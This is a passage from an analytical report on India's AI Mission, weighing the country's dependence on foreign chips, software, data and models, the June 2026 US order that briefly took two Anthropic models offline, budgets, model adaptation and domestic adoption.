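Even under a ban on new chips, India could keep training models of EKA-1's size for some years with the chips it has. Running around the clock, 34,000 GPUs provide 816,000 GPU-hours a day, slightly more than EKA-1's entire final run used. The real capacity is lower, since the pool includes slower chips and other customers are using it. But a ban would keep India from getting anywhere near the leading models, which need far bigger and newer clusters.

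The Mission has changed more in data centres, where its subsidies bring customers to companies such as Yotta and Sify. The buildings and most of the operators are Indian, though Netmagic belongs to Japan's NTT, but the chips and much of the capital are foreign. Yotta's cloud has more than 20,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, according to Nvidia. Neysa, an Indian AI cloud company, raised $1.2 billion in private funding in February 2026, half of it debt and half equity from investors such as the American firm Blackstone, and wants to buy about 20,000 Nvidia GPUs.

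### Software, data and weights

Sarvam AI, the Mission's first choice, relies on Nvidia for much more than chips. Nvidia's *Sarvam Brings Sovereign AI to 1.4 Billion People* describes how Sarvam AI trained on more than 4,096 H100s using Nvidia's networking equipment, Nemotron datasets and Megatron-LM software, which splits a model's training across many chips. Nvidia wrote this account to sell its products, so it may overstate its role. Still, Pratyush Kumar, a founder of Sarvam AI, gives Nvidia much of the credit in it.

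Dependence on foreign software is milder than dependence on foreign hardware. Megatron-LM is open source, so Indian developers could keep using and changing their copies if Nvidia stopped dealing with them. CUDA, the Nvidia software through which programs control the chips, is proprietary. Existing copies would keep working, but without updates or support.

Data is harder to classify. The Mission's repository has made more Indian text available, but Sarvam AI also used Nvidia's datasets, and Soket AI has not named the models that wrote EKA-1's synthetic text. Nobody can take back text that a developer has already downloaded, but a model trained on another model's writing reproduces some of its patterns and errors, so Indian models can reflect choices made abroad.

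The table shows what would happen if foreign suppliers stopped serving India tomorrow.

| Layer | What India would keep | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The GPUs already in its data centres, until they wear out | New chips and spare parts |
| Data centres | Indian-owned sites | Google's cloud, on which ZenteiQ trained Dhir |
| Training software | Copies of open-source programs and current drivers | Updates and support |
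| Data | Everything developers have downloaded | New text from foreign models and datasets |
| Weights | The Mission's models, and copies of foreign open ones | Later versions of the foreign models |
| Services | Indian services on Indian servers | ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, at once |

The Mission has reduced India's dependence most clearly in model weights, though India would also keep any foreign weights it had downloaded. Soket AI distributes EKA-1 through Hugging Face, an American company, so the government should make sure AIKosh has a copy.

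### The shutdown in June

A foreign supply of AI stopped in June 2026, after the US government told Anthropic on 12 June to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (2026), the government gave no details of its national security concern. Anthropic believed the concern was a "jailbreak", a way around the models' safeguards, that involved asking a model to find flaws in a program. The Week's *US order to restrict Claude backfires* (2026) reports that Anthropic objected that rival models could do the same thing.

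Anthropic had no way to block only foreigners, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 1 July it announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls, according to Webindia123's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

The effect on India seems to have been small. *Tech experts pitch for Sovereign AI as US blocks access* (2026) reported on 13 June that there was "no direct impact yet", although the experts called the order a wake-up call. India made up only 5.8 percent of Anthropic's customer base in 2025, according to Lakshmi T (2026, *Explained*). The order covered just two models, so customers could switch to an older Claude model or to another company.

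Keeping servers in India does not protect against an order like this. Anthropic now serves Indian customers from Amazon's data centres in India, as Lakshmi T describes. This can keep their data in the country, but Anthropic still controls the model and can withdraw it.

Another such order could hurt India more than the June one, which applied to foreign nationals both inside the United States and abroad. In June, American companies lost the models too. If AI companies learn to check nationality reliably, an American software firm could keep the best coding model while its Indian competitors lose it. India's IT industry employs 6 million people and earns $300 billion a year, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission*.

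That is a strong argument for having alternatives, but in June the alternatives were Chinese. The startup Lindy moved all its Claude traffic to DeepSeek, and Chinese open models took the top four places on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, according to Lakshmi T. An Indian company could have done the same, but there was no Mission model of similar quality to Fable 5 for it to switch to.

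Indians drew different lessons from this. Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* reports that the government began work on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure. According to Stan's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (2026), some people proposed a national fund of $5 billion a year, about 20 times the Mission's average annual budget, while others wanted India to embrace open-source models. Using open-source models is much cheaper and would have been enough in June, but it works only as long as someone abroad keeps publishing good ones.

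### Is India becoming a "digital colony"?

Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam AI, made the broadest case for Indian models at the Bengaluru Tech Summit in November. "We are exporting data and importing intelligence," he said, according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). He compared this with the colonial trade, in which India exported cotton and imported cloth. When Indians use a foreign chatbot, their questions help improve it, which attracts more users and leaves Indian companies further behind.

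The argument is partly right, because AI companies learn from their users, and a company with few Indian users has less chance to find out what Indians want. But it applies mainly to consumer chatbots. OpenAI, for example, doesn't train on its business customers' data by default. Cotton is also a poor comparison, because India can't use cotton it has exported, while an Indian company could still learn from the same person's questions if that person also used its service.

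Open weights don't fix the problem Raghavan describes. A bank that downloads EKA-1 and runs it offline sends nothing back to Soket AI, which is why the bank might want it. To learn from Indian users, an Indian company needs a popular service. Raghavan has an interest here, because Sarvam AI sells one.

Raghavan also said that almost 57 percent of people prefer to use AI in their own language, but this doesn't show that they care who made the model. Madva and colleagues give a better reason to worry about foreign developers. Most language models learn Indian languages largely from translations of English datasets, which mostly come from urban settings, so they miss differences within a language. For example, the Kannada word for money is *duddu* in Bengaluru and *rokka* in Dharwad, a city in the north of the same state. A model trained only on translations may never learn *rokka*.

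An Indian developer is better placed to notice this, but still has to collect the right text. Much of the Indian-language text that Soket AI has published comes from newspapers, research and government releases, where local words are probably rare too.

A more practical argument for these models is that they give Indian buyers bargaining power. If a ministry can run its helpline on a Sarvam model, a foreign supplier that doubles its price risks losing the contract. For this to work, the Indian model only has to be good enough for the helpline.

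Even without its own models, India has bargaining power because foreign companies want its customers. Madva and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 900 million Indian-language internet users. By August 2026 Anthropic had opened an office in Bengaluru and made three senior appointments for India in seven months. The government could ask for a lot in return for market access, such as guaranteed notice before a shutdown, although no company could promise to ignore an American order.

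### Is the budget too small to matter?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan capital spending of up to about $740 billion in 2026, according to figures Fortune reported in October. At that rate, they would spend the Mission's five-year budget of about $1.2 billion in about 14 hours.

This is a nearly decisive argument that the Mission can't put India level with the leading companies, but a much weaker one against small, useful models. At market prices, the chips for EKA-1's final run would have cost about $1.6 million, or 0.13 percent of the Mission's budget. Failed experiments, salaries and data add to that, but the government can clearly afford models of this size. Money becomes the main problem with the trillion-parameter models that Soket AI and Sarvam AI both plan.

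Private investors have begun to help fund Indian AI. Sarvam AI raised $234 million in June, nearly as much as the Mission's average annual budget, according to VCCircle's *Sarvam AI joins unicorn club with $234 mn cheque from HCL Tech* (2026). BasisPoint Insight's *India’s Sovereign AI Push Gets a Tailwind from Sarvam’s Round* reports that the Indian IT company HCLTech supplied $150 million of it, and argues that India has the engineers, the market and the language data but not the capital of the American companies. Foreign venture funds also invested in the round, so even the most prominent Indian AI company is partly foreign-owned.

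### Is it cheaper to adapt a foreign model?

Gnani.ai, another of the companies the Mission chose early on, tested this by building Evon v3.3 from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano. It added 32,000 tokens for Indian languages to Nvidia's vocabulary of 131,072. Each new token's starting parameters were the average of those of the existing tokens that had previously spelled it. Gnani.ai first trained only the new tokens' parameters, on about 3 billion tokens of text, and then trained the whole model further.

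Raj and colleagues report that the released Evon scored 5.2 points higher than Nvidia's model on a combined measure of Indian-language ability and 1.7 points lower in English. An unreleased version, trained with rewards designed for Indian languages, gained 14.6 points and lost 5.4. Both versions gained about three points in Indian languages for each point lost in English.

Adapting an existing model also provided much of the benefit of a new tokenizer. Evon needs 2.18 tokens per word across eight Indian languages, 38.6 percent fewer than Nvidia's model. But Gnani.ai did not target Odia or Punjabi, and the gain shrinks when people type these languages in Latin letters. Tamil takes 2.3 tokens per word in its own script and almost 6 in Latin letters.

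A team that adapts an existing model still needs people who understand how training works. In an early attempt, Gnani.ai's optimiser kept shrinking parameters that were supposed to stay fixed. They moved by about 4 percent, which was enough to badly damage the model's English. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, fell from the original model's 79 percent to 34 percent, where guessing would score 25 percent. Gnani.ai fixed this by restoring those parameters to their original values after every training step.

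Nvidia got better results with its own, much larger Nemotron 3.5 Super, even though Indian-language text made up only a tenth of the 100 billion tokens it added. The rest came from the previous training mixture. Nvidia reports these scores, in percent:

| Test in Indian languages | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MILU (Indian exam questions) | 72.5 | 77.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (difficult academic questions) | 51.8 | 56.8 |
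| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 84.2 | 92.8 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 90.7 | 96.8 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 72.7 | 82.5 |

Nvidia found no loss in English, unlike Gnani.ai, probably because so much of the text came from the earlier mixture. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter for each token, this stage took

6 × 12 billion × 100 billion = 7.2 × 10²¹ operations

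or about 5 percent of what EKA-1's pre-training took. The text was cheap as well. Nvidia's translation system needed 0.335 GPU-hours per million tokens of English, so translating enough for 10 billion Indian-language tokens would take around 2,000 GPU-hours, before quality checks.

The objection is correct about cost. For a government that only wants a good Hindi or Tamil model soon, adapting a strong open model is better value. Language coverage doesn't justify training from scratch either, since Nvidia generated text in all 22 scheduled languages and Chariot-1 supports ten Indian ones.

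One good reply is that the low price depends on someone else having paid for the original model. Nvidia publishes its models partly because they help it sell chips, and it could stop. Copies already in India would keep working, but they would fall further behind newer models every year. India would then find it hard to build a model from scratch if its engineers had only ever adapted existing ones.

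The other reply is that Gnani.ai has only partial control over Evon. Its report calls the model "sovereign", and the company can run and change it without anyone's permission, but it can't undo Nvidia's choices of training data. Soket AI chose the training data for EKA-1 itself.

EKA-1 and Evon have nearly the same layout and both have public weights, so they are unusually well suited to comparison. Running both on MILU with the same settings would give the Mission a fair idea of how much quality it gives up by training from scratch.

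### The Mission's other models

Sarvam AI's models are the strongest evidence that the Mission can produce something substantial. Its 105-billion-parameter model is four times the size of EKA-1, and the company has published both it and a 30-billion-parameter model. Sarvam says its planned trillion-parameter model is for work in coding, cybersecurity, biomolecules and additive manufacturing that it considers too hard for small models.

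BharatGen's Param2 has attracted less attention, although the consortium received the largest known award. Soket AI included the 17-billion-parameter model in its speed tests but not in its main quality comparison. Soket AI notes that SGLang, one of the two programs it used to run the models, doesn't support Param2 without extra work, so it had to leave Param2 out of half the speed tests. Developers choosing between free models will often pick the one that runs straight away, so BharatGen could do a lot for Param2's adoption by fixing its SGLang support.

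Avataar's Varya, a model with 14 billion parameters, makes and edits video. Krishnan launched it on 12 June, by coincidence the day of the American order, and presented it as an answer to people who doubted that India could build models. According to The Pioneer's *India won’t be second to anybody in developing AI models* (2026), Avataar's chief executive, Sravanth Aluru, said it generates video in 4 steps instead of 50, costs Rs 100 for 211 seconds, and is 27 times faster and cheaper than leading models.

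The 27-fold claim is plausible. Video models usually start from random noise and remove some of it at each step. Many run the network twice per step, once with the user's description and once without, to make the video follow the description more closely. Developers can train a model to use fewer steps and only one run per step. Going from 50 steps of two runs to 4 steps of one run reduces the work 25-fold. This technique is well known, and the video often loses some detail or movement, so Varya's price should be considered together with its quality.

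It is less clear how much of Varya is Indian. In The Pioneer's report of the launch, Aluru did not say whether Avataar trained it from scratch. Wan 2.1, an open video model from Alibaba, also comes in a 14-billion-parameter version that normally takes 50 steps. The match may be a coincidence, and adapting Wan would be legitimate, but a buyer who cares about sovereignty has reason to ask Avataar whether it did so.

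### Who uses Indian models?

Foreign AI services are far more popular with the Indian public than domestic ones. In February 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman said that 100 million Indians used ChatGPT every week, more than in any other country except the United States. Indian startups can't easily undercut foreign services on price, because in late 2025 OpenAI offered Indians a free year of its ChatGPT Go plan, and Google offered many customers of the mobile operator Jio 18 free months of its paid Gemini plan.

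Sarvam AI has the best record among the Mission's companies. According to Nvidia, the Aadhaar authority, UIDAI, uses Sarvam's AI to collect spoken feedback and send fraud alerts, and companies including Tata Capital and Infosys use it for identity checks, sales and customer support by phone and WhatsApp. Nvidia also claims that Sarvam AI "now reaches 1.4 billion Indians", but that is the population of India, all of whom UIDAI might one day contact. The number who have spoken to the system must be far smaller.

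The November models are at a very early stage, and none has a known paying customer. The Mission's competitions produced 20 AI systems in public institutions, but these are weak evidence of demand for the Mission's own models, because teams could have built them on foreign models.

Sarvam AI seems to have concluded that it needs to put more effort into sales. In November it hired Sashikumar Sreedharan, the former head of Google Cloud in India, as president and chief business officer. Business Today's *Sarvam’s next big bet* (2026) describes turning the company's research into a lasting business as the bigger test. Token Factory, the service Sarvam announced that month for running open-weight models, uses GPUs in India. A company that runs a foreign open model on it still depends on foreign developers for the next version, but no foreign company can cut off the current one. This protects customers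 from a shutdown like June's about as well as an Indian model would, which may give them a reason to buy the service.

Voice is the best opening for Indian companies. Hundreds of millions of Indians still use basic feature phones, according to Business Standard. They can't install a chatbot app, but they can ring a helpline. Banks and government departments will mostly be the ones buying these helplines. They need systems that work over Indian phone lines and in local languages, they care where the data goes, and they can't choose a supplier just because its app is free. Sarvam AI already works in this market, and Chariot's speech models would suit it. Foreign companies are entering too, and Meta has a speech recogniser for five Indian languages, so Indian companies may not have the market to themselves for long.
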